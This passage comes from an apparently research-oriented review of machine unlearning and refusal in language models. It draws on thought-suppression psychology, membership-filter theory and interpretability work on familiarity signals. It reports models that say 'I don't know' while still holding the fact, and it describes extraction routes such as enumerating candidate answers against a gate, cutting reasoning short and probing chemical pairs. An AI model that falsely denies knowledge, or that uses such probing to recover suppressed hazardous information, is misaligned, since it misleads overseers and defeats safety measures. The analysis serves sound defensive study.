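where X is the banned word, ℓ is the length of the filler on a scale from 0 to 1, p is the probability of the word, and μ_base is the average of log₂ p for the longest 5% of fillers. A positive Δ means that the banned word is more likely than it is after a very long filler.

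Eight of the nine models had a clearly positive Δ soon after the instruction, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect. Related filler generally produced the largest values and repetition the smallest.

Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but the baseline doesn't support the name. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and recent words usually have more influence than those a thousand tokens back. The same curve could appear if the prompt had said "sheep are woolly", with no ban. Showing a rebound would require the word to be more likely after "do not mention sheep" than after a neutral mention at the same distance.

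The experiment also can't show what happens under heavy load. Δ averages zero for the longest fillers by construction, and in the eight models with a clear effect, Δ fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range, usually much sooner. This measure shows rebound fading with longer distractors, although the researchers write that it intensifies. Filler is also an odd substitute for mental load. A model that reads filler after an instruction is more like a person after a delay than a person who is doing two things at once, such as memorising a number while suppressing a thought.

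Their work on attention heads is more informative, because they disabled heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured the effect on the banned word. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Some 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest suppressing heads were mostly in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying ones in layers 12 to 17. Separate components therefore do seem to have opposite effects on the word. It is unclear whether the amplifying heads have anything to do with the ban, since they may be ordinary copying heads that make any recent word more likely. Disabling them in prompts that mention sheep without banning the word would help to test this.

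### Hiding an answer that the model can see

The result most similar to Wegner's comes from a practical problem in training. Developers often have a question and a good answer but no reasoning connecting them, so they show a model both and ask it to write the reasoning. The model tends to argue backwards from the answer. An obvious remedy is to tell it to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end.

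Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested that remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They measured how much the visible answer guided the writing at each step:

A = (1/T) Σ_t [ H(r_t | Q, r_<t) − H(r_t | Q, a, r_<t) ]

Q is the question and a is the answer. The text has T tokens, r_t is the token at step t, and r_<t is everything before it. H is the *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A is high when seeing the answer makes the model much more certain about the next token.

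The researchers placed the results on a scale from reasoning written without the answer (low) to a copy of the answer (high). Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording between reasoning and answer, from 41.9 to 40.2. But the reasoning's step-by-step dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5, and to 52.7 with a harsher instruction that included threats. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's monitor, arguing that the model has to keep checking its text against the answer to avoid giving it away.

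This comparison is better than most because the answer is in the prompt whether or not the model has to hide it. But the increase is modest, and the evidence doesn't fully support the explanation. An instruction to save the answer for the end also implies that the answer matters and that the text should lead to it. That could tie the reasoning to the answer without any checking. A prompt that stressed that the answer matters but didn't ask the model to hide it would distinguish between the two explanations.

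Peng and colleagues got better results by having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then follow it. This reduced dependence on the answer to 33.3. Giving the model something specific to do worked better than giving it something to avoid. The red Volkswagen is a loose parallel, since it mainly helped after suppression had ended.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

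A prompt instruction has to be present every time, and a user may find a way around it. Training a model to decline makes the behaviour part of the model. In the usual method, which Maini and colleagues applied to their invented authors, the developer takes the questions in the forget set and replaces each answer with a phrase such as "I don't know". The model then trains on these pairs together with ordinary questions and answers from the retain set. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, write the quantity that training minimises as

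L = L(D_r, w) + L(D_f^idk, w)

where w stands for the model's weights, D_r for the retain set and D_f^idk for the forget set with its new answers. Each L is low when the model gives a high probability to the answers in that set.

The second term trains the model to reply "I don't know" when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The first term penalises the model if it stops answering questions about other authors. Together, they reward the model for distinguishing the forgotten authors from the rest, so this training encourages it to learn the topic information it needs to refuse.

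Neither term directly trains the model to forget the father's profession. The true answer becomes less likely as an opening, because the probabilities of all openings must add up to one and "I don't know" now has most of the total. But the true answer no longer appears in the training data, so nothing acts directly on the association between the author and the profession. Changing the first few words of the reply is enough to meet the training objective. This would explain why a model can decline to answer an open question and still pick the right option on a forced-choice test, as Gu and colleagues found for hazardous biology.

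### An answer that appears before the refusal

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to see this inside a model. They wanted a model to withhold a fact from some users and not others, so they specified in the prompt what it should forget. When asked "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?", the model had to reply "forgot" if the word "Paris" appeared between special markers before the question, but answer normally if the marked word was "Japan".

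On test questions about real authors, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 replied "forgot" to 85% of those that called for it and answered 80% of the others correctly. On general-knowledge questions, which its fine-tuning had not covered, the figures were 92% and 43%. Without fine-tuning, a plain instruction to forget never produced the required reply.

The researchers used the *logit lens* to see how the model arrived at its reply. This method passes the activity at an intermediate layer directly to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers, to show which word the model would produce at that point. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared as the model read the end of the prompt, whether the marked word was "Paris" or "Japan", so the model was recalling the answer and not just repeating the marked word. "Forgot" appeared only in the last layer, at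 the end of the prompt. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that language models "pretend to forget".

The task explains much of this. The question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model has to work out that the answer is Paris to determine that the ban applies. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Sartre's censor, which has to know what it is holding back, but that is because the researchers defined the forbidden material by the answer. A model trained to decline every question that names Hsiao Yun-Hwa doesn't need to recall the father's profession first.

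The evidence for a late switch is also patchy. The researchers scored how consistently the correct answer was the lens's top choice across the layers. In models whose earlier layers could change during fine-tuning, the score was only 0.02 to 0.06 on questions about the authors, though it reached 0.42 on general knowledge. In models where only the last layer was fine-tuned, it was almost always zero. The researchers took that zero as a sign of aggressive forgetting, but fine-tuning the last layer can't have removed anything from the layers before it, so the zero shows that the lens can miss knowledge that is still there. The finding is best taken as an early demonstration that a model can recall an answer and then say it has forgotten, but it doesn't establish how often trained refusals work this way.

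### Burying a fact under other facts

Some methods train the model on false or irrelevant statements about a subject, which neither erases the fact nor teaches the model to refuse. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) call this *obfuscation* and argue that it adds knowledge instead of removing it. By their standard, a model has unlearned where someone was born if its probabilities for the possible birthplaces have about the same entropy, or uncertainty, as those of a model that never saw the fact. They add that a well-behaved assistant this uncertain will refuse to answer, but the model that Cho and colleagues tested kept guessing about facts it did not know.

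Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten real people with Wikipedia articles. The obfuscation method they examined most closely, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. Afterwards, the model's answers gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian. They also placed the German village of Rantzau in New York State, so the false statements had spread beyond the people they were meant to hide.

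Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. The resulting model declined 93% of open questions about the ten people, typically replying that it had found no information, while the WHP+ model declined 9%. The researchers partly selected for this behaviour, because they adjusted the strength of training until the model refused to write about the person. The result is still notable because the training included no refusals.

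They then gave the models new multiple-choice questions with five options, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The original model was right 74% of the time, the WHP+ model 37% and the DF-MCQ model 19%. The WHP+ model still had some of the facts. For one pair of people, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the original model.

Yes-or-no questions give less clear evidence. The WHP+ model agreed with every true statement about the ten people, but it also agreed with every false one, so its agreement is not evidence of knowledge. When the researchers made the DF-MCQ model choose between yes and no, it answered yes to 78% of true statements and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. The difference may mean that some knowledge survived, but it may also reflect reasonable guesses, such as inferring a nationality from a name, and there were only 23 true statements.

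A score of 19% is what we would expect from a model that doesn't know the answers, but the test closely resembles the training. A model could pass by learning to spread its probabilities evenly whenever a question concerns Benedetto Varchi, while still keeping his birthplace in its weights. Trying to recover the facts with further training would have been a better check, but Sun and colleagues did not do this. Their results are good evidence that WHP+ hides facts, but weaker evidence that DF-MCQ removes them.

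### Models that reason before they refuse

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to train to refuse, because the forgotten fact can appear in the reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No added written reasoning to the invented-author questions and fine-tuned a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on them. They compared three ways of training it to say "I don't know". The first replaced only the final answer and did not train the model on the reasoning. The second replaced both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". The third supplied new reasoning that discusses the question, becomes hesitant and ends without an answer.

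They scored forgetting separately for the final answers and for the reasoning, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

| What "I don't know" training replaced | Answers, 2 authors | Reasoning, 2 authors | Answers, 20 authors | Reasoning, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning and answer, with a flat refusal | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and answer, with hesitant reasoning | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

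With two authors to forget, the model trained only on final answers almost never gave the right answer, but its reasoning still contained nearly everything it was supposed to have lost. Anyone reading that reasoning could see the father's profession, followed by a claim not to know it. Hesitant reasoning gave a better balance but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. With 20 authors, none of the three versions worked well.

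The researchers also cut the reasoning step short, either by forcing it to be empty or by replacing it with a short statement that the question needed little thought. Several models that seemed to have forgotten the authors then answered correctly again. After four rounds of training, the model with flat refusals appeared to have forgotten completely when it reasoned in its usual way, but it still scored highly when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Its refusal seems to have depended on starting the reply in a particular way, and removing that start brought the answers back without retraining.

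### Which of Wegner's predictions hold

Wegner's central claim, that trying to avoid a thought makes it more accessible, mostly does not hold for language models. A banned concept remains readable, but usually less readable than one the model has been asked to use, and in Kowalski and colleagues' tests it was no more detectable than a concept nobody had mentioned. Peng and colleagues' result, the main exception, suggests that a ban can backfire when the model has to write towards the concept it is hiding.

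No one yet knows whether a second task makes suppression backfire, because the only experiment designed to test this used a measure that couldn't show it. Some evidence supports two separable processes, since disabling some attention heads makes a banned word more likely, while disabling others, the amplifying heads, makes it less likely. But Wegner's monitor also catches lapses, and nobody in these studies tested whether disabling the amplifying heads also made a model worse at detecting that it had broken the ban.

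None of these studies lifted a ban partway through a conversation to look for a rebound, or compared a ban on one item with a ban on many. Both would be easy to do. Wegner's explanation for the rebound in people was that they came to associate the white bear with light switches and tables. A rebound in a model would need a different explanation, because the model would carry the earlier ban forward only through the text still in its context.

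These experiments can't test the remaining prediction, that a system which has lost the information will show no such effects. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so it removes nothing in Deeb and Roger's sense. Takashiro and colleagues' models recalled the answer before denying it, and the reasoning models gave it again when their reasoning was cut short. DF-MCQ is the only method here that might have removed a fact, and nobody has shown that it did. All of this evidence is about models that keep quiet about something they still know. It doesn't show that a model needs to keep an answer to refuse the question.

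## How much information a refusal gate must hold

A *refusal gate* is whatever causes a system to decline a request. It can be a habit trained into the model's weights or a separate program that reads each request first. If every working gate had to contain the forgotten material, no model could both forget a subject and reliably refuse it. Information theory can test whether a gate must contain that material, because it measures how much information the gate needs and separates information about the topic from information about the answers.

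### The claim in symbols

W stands for the weights of the system, including any separate gate, T for membership in the forgotten topic (here, a list of names), and A for the answers to questions about the people on the list. The mutual information I(W;T) is the number of bits that someone with full access to W could learn about the list. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(W;A | T), where the bar means "given", is the number of bits about the answers that W would add for someone who already had the list. Both quantities assume that the list and the answers could have been different, as in Deeb and Roger's example of a World Health Organization founded in 1949.

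A gate keyed to the topic needs the first quantity to be positive but allows the second to be zero:

I(W;T) > 0 and I(W;A | T) = 0

To prove the first half, suppose I(W;T) were zero. The weights would then be statistically independent of the list, so the gate would decline questions about a person equally often whether or not that person was on the list. To prove the second half, suppose a programmer who has never seen the profiles builds a gate from the names alone and attaches it to a model retrained without the forget set. The answers could then influence the system only through the list, so someone who already has the list learns nothing more about the answers from W.

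This assumes that the retained data contain nothing about the answers, which is not always true. Some definitions of unlearning account for this overlap. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) targets only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set, and *LoTUS* (2025) separates information specific to the forgotten examples from information that the training data share. In the notation used here, the retained data would appear with T after the bar.

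A person's name is often a clue to where they were born, so a gate that holds a list of names can leak some information about the answers. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem, implies that a gate built only from the list can reveal no more about the answers than the list itself does.

So the general claim is false, and a gate need not preserve what the developer erased. But the proof shows only that a gate can exist without that information. A model trained to refuse may not have such a gate, and its replies can't show whether it does. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any model that seems to have forgotten something, there is another model with exactly the same outputs that keeps all the original features in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. A refusing model could likewise contain an unused copy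 of every profile.

### The smallest possible gate

Computer scientists have studied gates of this kind since the 1970s under another name. Carter and colleagues (1978), in *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers*, considered procedures that must accept every item on a list but may also accept a small fraction of other items. Write n for the number of items on the list and ε for the false-alarm rate, the fraction of other items that the procedure accepts by mistake. They showed that it needs at least

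n log₂(1/ε) bits

or log₂(1/ε) bits per item, when the possible items greatly outnumber those on the list.

Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, give a proof by counting. Each state of the gate's memory accepts a fixed set of names, roughly a fraction ε of the u possible names. That state works only for lists that lie entirely inside the accepted set, and a random list of n names does so with probability about εⁿ. Covering every possible list therefore takes about (1/ε)ⁿ states, and distinguishing that many states takes n log₂(1/ε) bits. When u is larger than n²/ε, the true minimum is at most a constant number of bits below this.

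Carter's bound is about storage space. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a version for mutual information, so it applies directly to I(W;T). It also covers gates that miss some of the listed names. If m is the fraction missed, the minimum number of bits per name is

(1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/ε) + m log₂(m/(1 − ε))

for long lists that make up a tiny share of all possible names. With no misses this reduces to log₂(1/ε). At one false alarm in 1,000, a gate that misses a tenth of the names still needs 8.5 bits for each, compared with 10 for a gate that misses none.

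### Ten thousand names

Suppose a developer has to make a model forget 10,000 people and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 other names. The gate then needs at least log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits per person, for a total of about 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes). If the model had learned 20 facts about each person, each with 1,024 equally likely values, each fact would take 10 bits, and the answers would take 10,000 × 20 × 10 = 2,000,000 bits (250 kilobytes). For Hsiao Yun-Hwa alone, the gate would need about 10 bits and the answers 200.

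| What the system stores about 10,000 people | Bits | Kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible gate | 100,000 | 12.5 |
| Smallest possible gate for a list that changes | 114,000 | 14 |
| Gate built as a Bloom filter | 144,000 | 18 |
| Exact list, out of 8 billion people | 210,000 | 26 |
| 20 answers about each person | 2,000,000 | 250 |

A *Bloom filter* is a simple, widely used gate made of a long row of bits, all 0 at first. For each listed name, about ten *hash functions*, which scramble any text into a number, pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. The gate later accepts a name if all of its positions contain a 1. The row is computed only from the names, so it holds no information about the answers beyond what the names reveal. The minimum size is higher for a list that changes, as it would if deletion requests kept arriving. Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou (2025)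 proved in *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* that the increase is about 1.44 bits per name.

The answers cannot double as the list to save space. *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* (2023) proves that a structure that recognises listed items and also returns r bits about each one needs at least n(r + log₂(1/ε)) bits, minus a constant. In the example, the two requirements add up to about 2,100,000 bits. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe a structure that stores the answers without storing the list. It can tell the girls' names from the boys' names in a collection of n names using little more than n bits, but for a name outside the collection it returns an arbitrary answer, much as a language model confabulates.

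The example assumes that the names are selected at random and that the answers are independent and evenly spread. A list that followed a rule, such as everyone who worked for one company, might need far fewer bits. If half of all people shared the most common value of a fact, that fact would carry about 6 bits instead of 10. The proof's condition on u would also require more than 100 billion possible names, but using 8 billion, about the number of people alive, lowers the minimum by only 18 bits.

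At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the gate would wrongly decline questions about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. A rate of one in a million would still affect 8,000 people, and the gate would need nearly twice as many bits. Extra bits don't help when people share a name, because a gate that checks only names can't tell them apart. *The Bloomier Filter* (Chazelle, Kilian and colleagues, 2004) opens with a ticket agent's remark, "Oh boy, here is another David Nelson", from news coverage of passengers whose name caused them trouble at airports.

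A small gate isn't necessarily safe either. In the example, 100,000 bits would be enough to store 5% of the answers. The bound gives the minimum number of bits a gate needs, regardless of what they encode, so a developer still has to check that I(W;A | T) is close to zero.

### Why a trained network may hold more

Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks' outputs contained about 12% more information about the list than the minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights on 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers, its outputs contained 14% to 22% more than the minimum. These percentages measure only the information in the outputs. The weights must hold at least that much and could hold much more, so the networks may be much further above the minimum.

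Training rewards correct outputs and usually does little to make a gate compact. The small networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and the fine-tuned model stored about 0.2 bits per trainable weight. At those rates, a gate for 10,000 names would need about 50,000 weights in a small network built for the purpose, or roughly half a million trainable weights in a fine-tuned model. A model with billions of weights has room for both the gate and the answers, so lack of space won't force the answers out. If a model already has the profiles, the easiest gate to learn may also be one built on the patterns of activity it used to recall them. This is a conjecture about training that is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them.

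Some forms of deletion require a model to store more information than it otherwise would. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) studied methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to delete, and must produce nearly the same model as retraining without those examples. One of their learners marks a boundary by storing the leftmost positive example. If that example is deleted, retraining would move the boundary to the next positive example, which the model never stored. In their setting, preparing for any m deletions requires on the order of m times as much information as ordinary learning. The extra information concerns the remaining data rather than refusal, and a developer could keep it outside the model.

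### Gates keyed to the answer

A developer might prefer a narrower gate that lets the model discuss Hsiao Yun-Hwa but blocks any text that gives the father's real profession. Somebody could then ask the system to repeat "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a dentist", then the same sentence with "bus driver", and so on through every profession. The system would refuse only the true sentence. With 1,024 candidate professions, finding it takes at most 1,023 attempts.

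If the gate makes no mistakes and the list of candidates is complete, this proves that the gate preserves the answer. Anyone with W can work out A, so I(W;A | T) is the full 10 bits. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the gate would also decline about one wrong profession on average, leaving the attacker with about two candidates instead of 1,024. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of attempts, but not once the weights are public.

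A gate triggered by the author's name refuses all 1,024 sentences, so the same attack reveals nothing about the father. The models that Takashiro and colleagues trained to reply "forgot" were closer to a gate triggered by the answer, because the answer determined whether the ban applied.

Trained gates may fall between the two. A model might refuse most questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but refuse slightly more often when the question contains the correct profession. Researchers could check this by putting true and false answers into otherwise identical questions and comparing the refusal rates. A reliable difference would mean that the model still has some information about the answer, while equal rates would be only weak evidence that it has none.

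### When one-way storage helps

Websites face a similar problem with passwords. A server has to recognise the right password, but a thief who copies the server's files should not be able to read the password from them. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual solution. The server stores y = f(w), where w is the password and f is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the server applies f and compares the result with y.

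This hides the password without removing it. Since y normally fits only one plausible password, the mutual information is still high, and by Deeb and Roger's standard the server hasn't forgotten anything. The protection comes from the work of finding w, which depends on how many candidates there are. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than 20 quadrillion years. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and a thief could try them all in 17 minutes even at ten guesses per second.

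Better hashing can't make the four-digit code secure. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires servers to use a deliberately slow function and to add a *salt*, a random string, to each password before hashing it. The salt prevents a thief from using one precomputed table against every user, but Dodis and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the password any less predictable. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) make a similar point about companies that hash personal data and call it anonymous. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer making a billion guesses per second could try them all in ten seconds.

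Most personal facts are more like the four-digit code. A hashed record of the father's profession would be even easier to crack, because there are only 1,024 possible professions. One-way storage is more promising for long, unpredictable material. For example, to stop a model from reproducing a page of an unpublished novel, a gate could store a hash of that page, and nobody could recover the text by guessing.

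That works only if the gate reacts to the whole text at once. If the gate responds only when all 20 facts about one person are right, an attacker has 2²⁰⁰ combinations to try. If it responds to each fact separately, the attacker needs at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 attempts. A gate that blocked single sentences from the novel would be weaker for the same reason.

We also have no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a one-way function. Someone with a neural gate's weights can calculate which small changes to a text bring it closer to triggering a refusal, and so may find the forbidden answer much faster than by trying every candidate.

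### When membership is the secret

The argument so far assumes that the list itself is harmless, so it doesn't cover a list of a clinic's patients. The fact to be forgotten there is that someone was a patient, so A (what should be forgotten) and T (the list) are the same. I(W;A | T) is zero however much the gate reveals, because anyone who has the list already knows who the patients were. The relevant quantity is I(W;T), which a gate that works from the list can't reduce to zero. The original claim is therefore true in this case, and the gate preserves the information the developer wanted to erase.

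*No, Hashing Still Doesn't Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), a blog post about the FTC's warning, describes the case of BetterHelp, an online counselling service. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had shared customers' hashed email addresses with Facebook, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements. A customer's presence on BetterHelp's list was secret, even though the email address itself hardly was.

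False alarms only partly hide who is a patient. If a gate refuses questions about every patient and about one in 1,000 other people, a refusal multiplies the odds that someone is a patient by 1,000. An employer who thought there was a 1% chance that an applicant had attended the clinic would raise that to 91% after a refusal. A higher false-alarm rate weakens this evidence, but even a gate that wrongly refused questions about half of all other people would double the odds.

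*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) offers a definition of unlearning that suits such cases: an adversary must be unable to tell the unlearned model from a control model. A gate for listed patients fails this test if the control model answers the same questions. Deleting the data without adding a gate doesn't always hide the request either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted data exactly from simple image classifiers, then tested whether an attacker could identify the deleted records. Attackers did no better than chance when they saw only the new model. When they could compare it with the old one, they scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

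The best remedy is probably a broader rule. A model that declines health questions about every private individual doesn't need a list of patients, so its refusals reveal nothing about any particular patient. It will also decline some questions it could have answered harmlessly.

### Descriptions instead of names

A gate that recognises only "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" misses misspellings, translations and descriptions such as "the person who wrote" followed by a book title. If each of 10,000 people on the list had ten such aliases and the gate stored each one separately, it would need about 1,000,000 bits, half as many as the answers take up. Regular variations, such as common misspellings, would take fewer bits because one rule covers many of them.

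Descriptions cause a more serious problem than size, because a gate may need some of the forgotten facts to recognise who is being described. If it must recognise "the Taiwanese novelist whose father was a dentist", an attacker can try different professions and see which one triggers a refusal. The refusal reveals the father's profession because the gate is keyed to that fact. I(W;A | T) can be zero only for facts that the gate doesn't use to identify people, so the developer must choose which facts to use as identifiers and accept that the gate will retain them.

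Tolerating small differences has a similar drawback. Dodis and colleagues studied how to store a helper value that lets a system recover a secret from an approximate copy of it. They proved that the more variation the system tolerates, the less of the secret can stay hidden. If the secret is a random string of seven bits and the copy may have one wrong bit, at most four bits can stay hidden from somebody who sees the helper value. Recovering a secret is harder than recognising it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to refusal gates. But a tolerant gate is also easier to trigger by guessing. Finding an exact seven-bit secret can take 127 guesses, while one of 16 well-chosen guesses is certain to be within one bit of it. Paraphrases have no such simple measure of distance, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for them.

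### Fields whose vocabulary is part of the skill

Lists of people are a favourable case because a name reveals little about the person's life. In a technical field, though, the words that mark a request as dangerous are often part of what an expert knows. A gate for requests about making a pathogen more transmissible might have to recognise the relevant genes, laboratory techniques and cell lines. Somebody who extracted that vocabulary would know roughly what to study. I(W;A | T) could still be zero, but only because T would already contain so much of the answer.

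A precise gate can reveal a lot about what it blocks. Suppose it declines questions that mention a dangerous pair of chemicals together but allows questions about either one alone. A program could test all 124,750 pairs of 500 common chemicals in an afternoon and find the dangerous ones. A gate that declined every question about combining chemicals would reveal much less, but chemistry students would find the model nearly useless.

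This trade-off follows from the argument about answer-keyed gates, but no theorem yet quantifies it for a real field. Its severity depends on how much expertise a model needs to recognise the field at all. Coarse recognition may need little expertise, since models trained without a field's texts can apparently still recognise the field, though not its subfields.

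## Refusing because nothing is recognised

A model could also decline questions about a forgotten subject without holding any description of it, if it declined by default and answered only when it recognised the subject. If the model no longer recognised Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it would decline a question about the author's father for the same reason it would decline questions about people who never appeared in its training data.

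This is compatible with the proof that a gate must carry some information about the list of forgotten names. A model that recognises 199 of the 200 invented authors differs from one that recognises all 200, so somebody with the full list could find the missing name by trying each one. But the model has no record of that name. It stores only what it needs to recognise the other 199, most of which it needs anyway to answer questions about them.

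### How people know that they don't know

Most people asked for a stranger's phone number say at once that they don't know it. Kolers and Palef drew attention to these fast judgments in *Knowing Not* (1976). The speed suggests that people don't always search their memories before saying "I don't know", because a failed search should take longer.

Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed an explanation in *Decisions About Ignorance* (1981). People first search quickly for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they say so quickly and confidently. If they find something, they have to examine it, and may conclude only after some thought that it doesn't settle the question. Someone who has read two of an author's novels may therefore take longer to say they don't know where the author was born than someone who has never heard of the author.

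In their experiments, people memorised simple sentences, some of which stated that a fact was unknown. They were later slower to say "I don't know" about those facts than about facts that no sentence had mentioned, because they had something relevant to find in memory. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories in six further experiments.

A model trained to say "I don't know" about Hsiao Yun-Hwa has learned something about the name, like the people who memorised those sentences, whereas a model that declines because the name is unfamiliar is more like someone who never saw a sentence about it.

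Someone who sincerely says "I don't know" may still remember something, though. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* (1974; TOT stands for "tip of the tongue") found that people who said they had no knowledge of a word could still pick out some correct information about it. Part of this came from knowing what words of that type have in common, and part was specific to the missing word. Only the specific part shows that some memory of the word survived. Tests of a model that has forgotten the father's profession have to make the same distinction, because the model could correctly guess a common profession without remembering it.

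### A refusal that is on by default

Language models have internal signals that could support the quick kind of judgment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

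They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For each pattern they calculated

s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known entities for which the pattern is active at the end of the name, and f_unknown is the same share for unknown entities. A score near 1 means that the pattern is active almost only for known entities, and a score near −1 means the reverse.

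The best patterns worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". These patterns are *familiarity signals*, which track whether the model has seen something before. They may partly reflect whether training ever adjusted how the model handles those particular words.

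To see whether the signals affect refusals, the researchers added them to the model's activity while it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activity, d is the direction of the pattern and α is the strength of the push. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

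Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns using the base model, before the extra training that turns it into a chat assistant and teaches it to refuse. They suggest that the later training connected refusals to an existing signal. They also found that the "unknown" pattern reduces how much fact-retrieving heads attend to the name. Pushing a model towards "unknown" may therefore make it worse at recalling facts as well as more likely to refuse.

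Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses by default. Some internal features push the model to reply that it has too little information, whatever the question. When a question names Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit that default, and the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name "Michael Batkin", so the default stays on and it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

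Other interventions were less successful. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers usually had to push features well beyond their ordinary levels to see an effect. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The results are good evidence that such a default exists in this model, but they don't show how much the model's refusals depend on it.

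### How much depends on familiarity

Familiarity also comes in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from famous to obscure, and added 240 invented ones. Probes read the activity of twelve models at the end of a question, before the models began to answer. The probes could distinguish real entities from invented ones in all four model families.

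In models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score also tended to rise with the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which do not specialise in Polish, the correlation was never above 0.11. In the two Polish models that Brzezinka could compare with the models they were built from, the extra training had raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36, so the signal does seem to depend on the text a model was trained on. Spelling may explain some of the probes' success. A classifier given only the letters of a name scored 0.79 at telling real entities from invented ones, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes on the largest model in each family.

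Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the tested models that ever refused. The intervention was

h_new = h + α · rms(h) · d

where h is the activity at one layer, rms(h) is its typical size and d points from the average activity for unfamiliar athletes towards the average for familiar ones. The dose α is positive for a push towards "familiar" and negative for a push towards "unfamiliar". The test used 42 athletes of each kind:

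| Athletes | Refusals without a push | Pushed towards familiar (α = 8) | Pushed towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

The refusal rate changed steadily with the strength of the push. When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who did not exist. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the text into nonsense, so the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the model. But Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, and pushed the model's activity throughout the reply as well as at the question.

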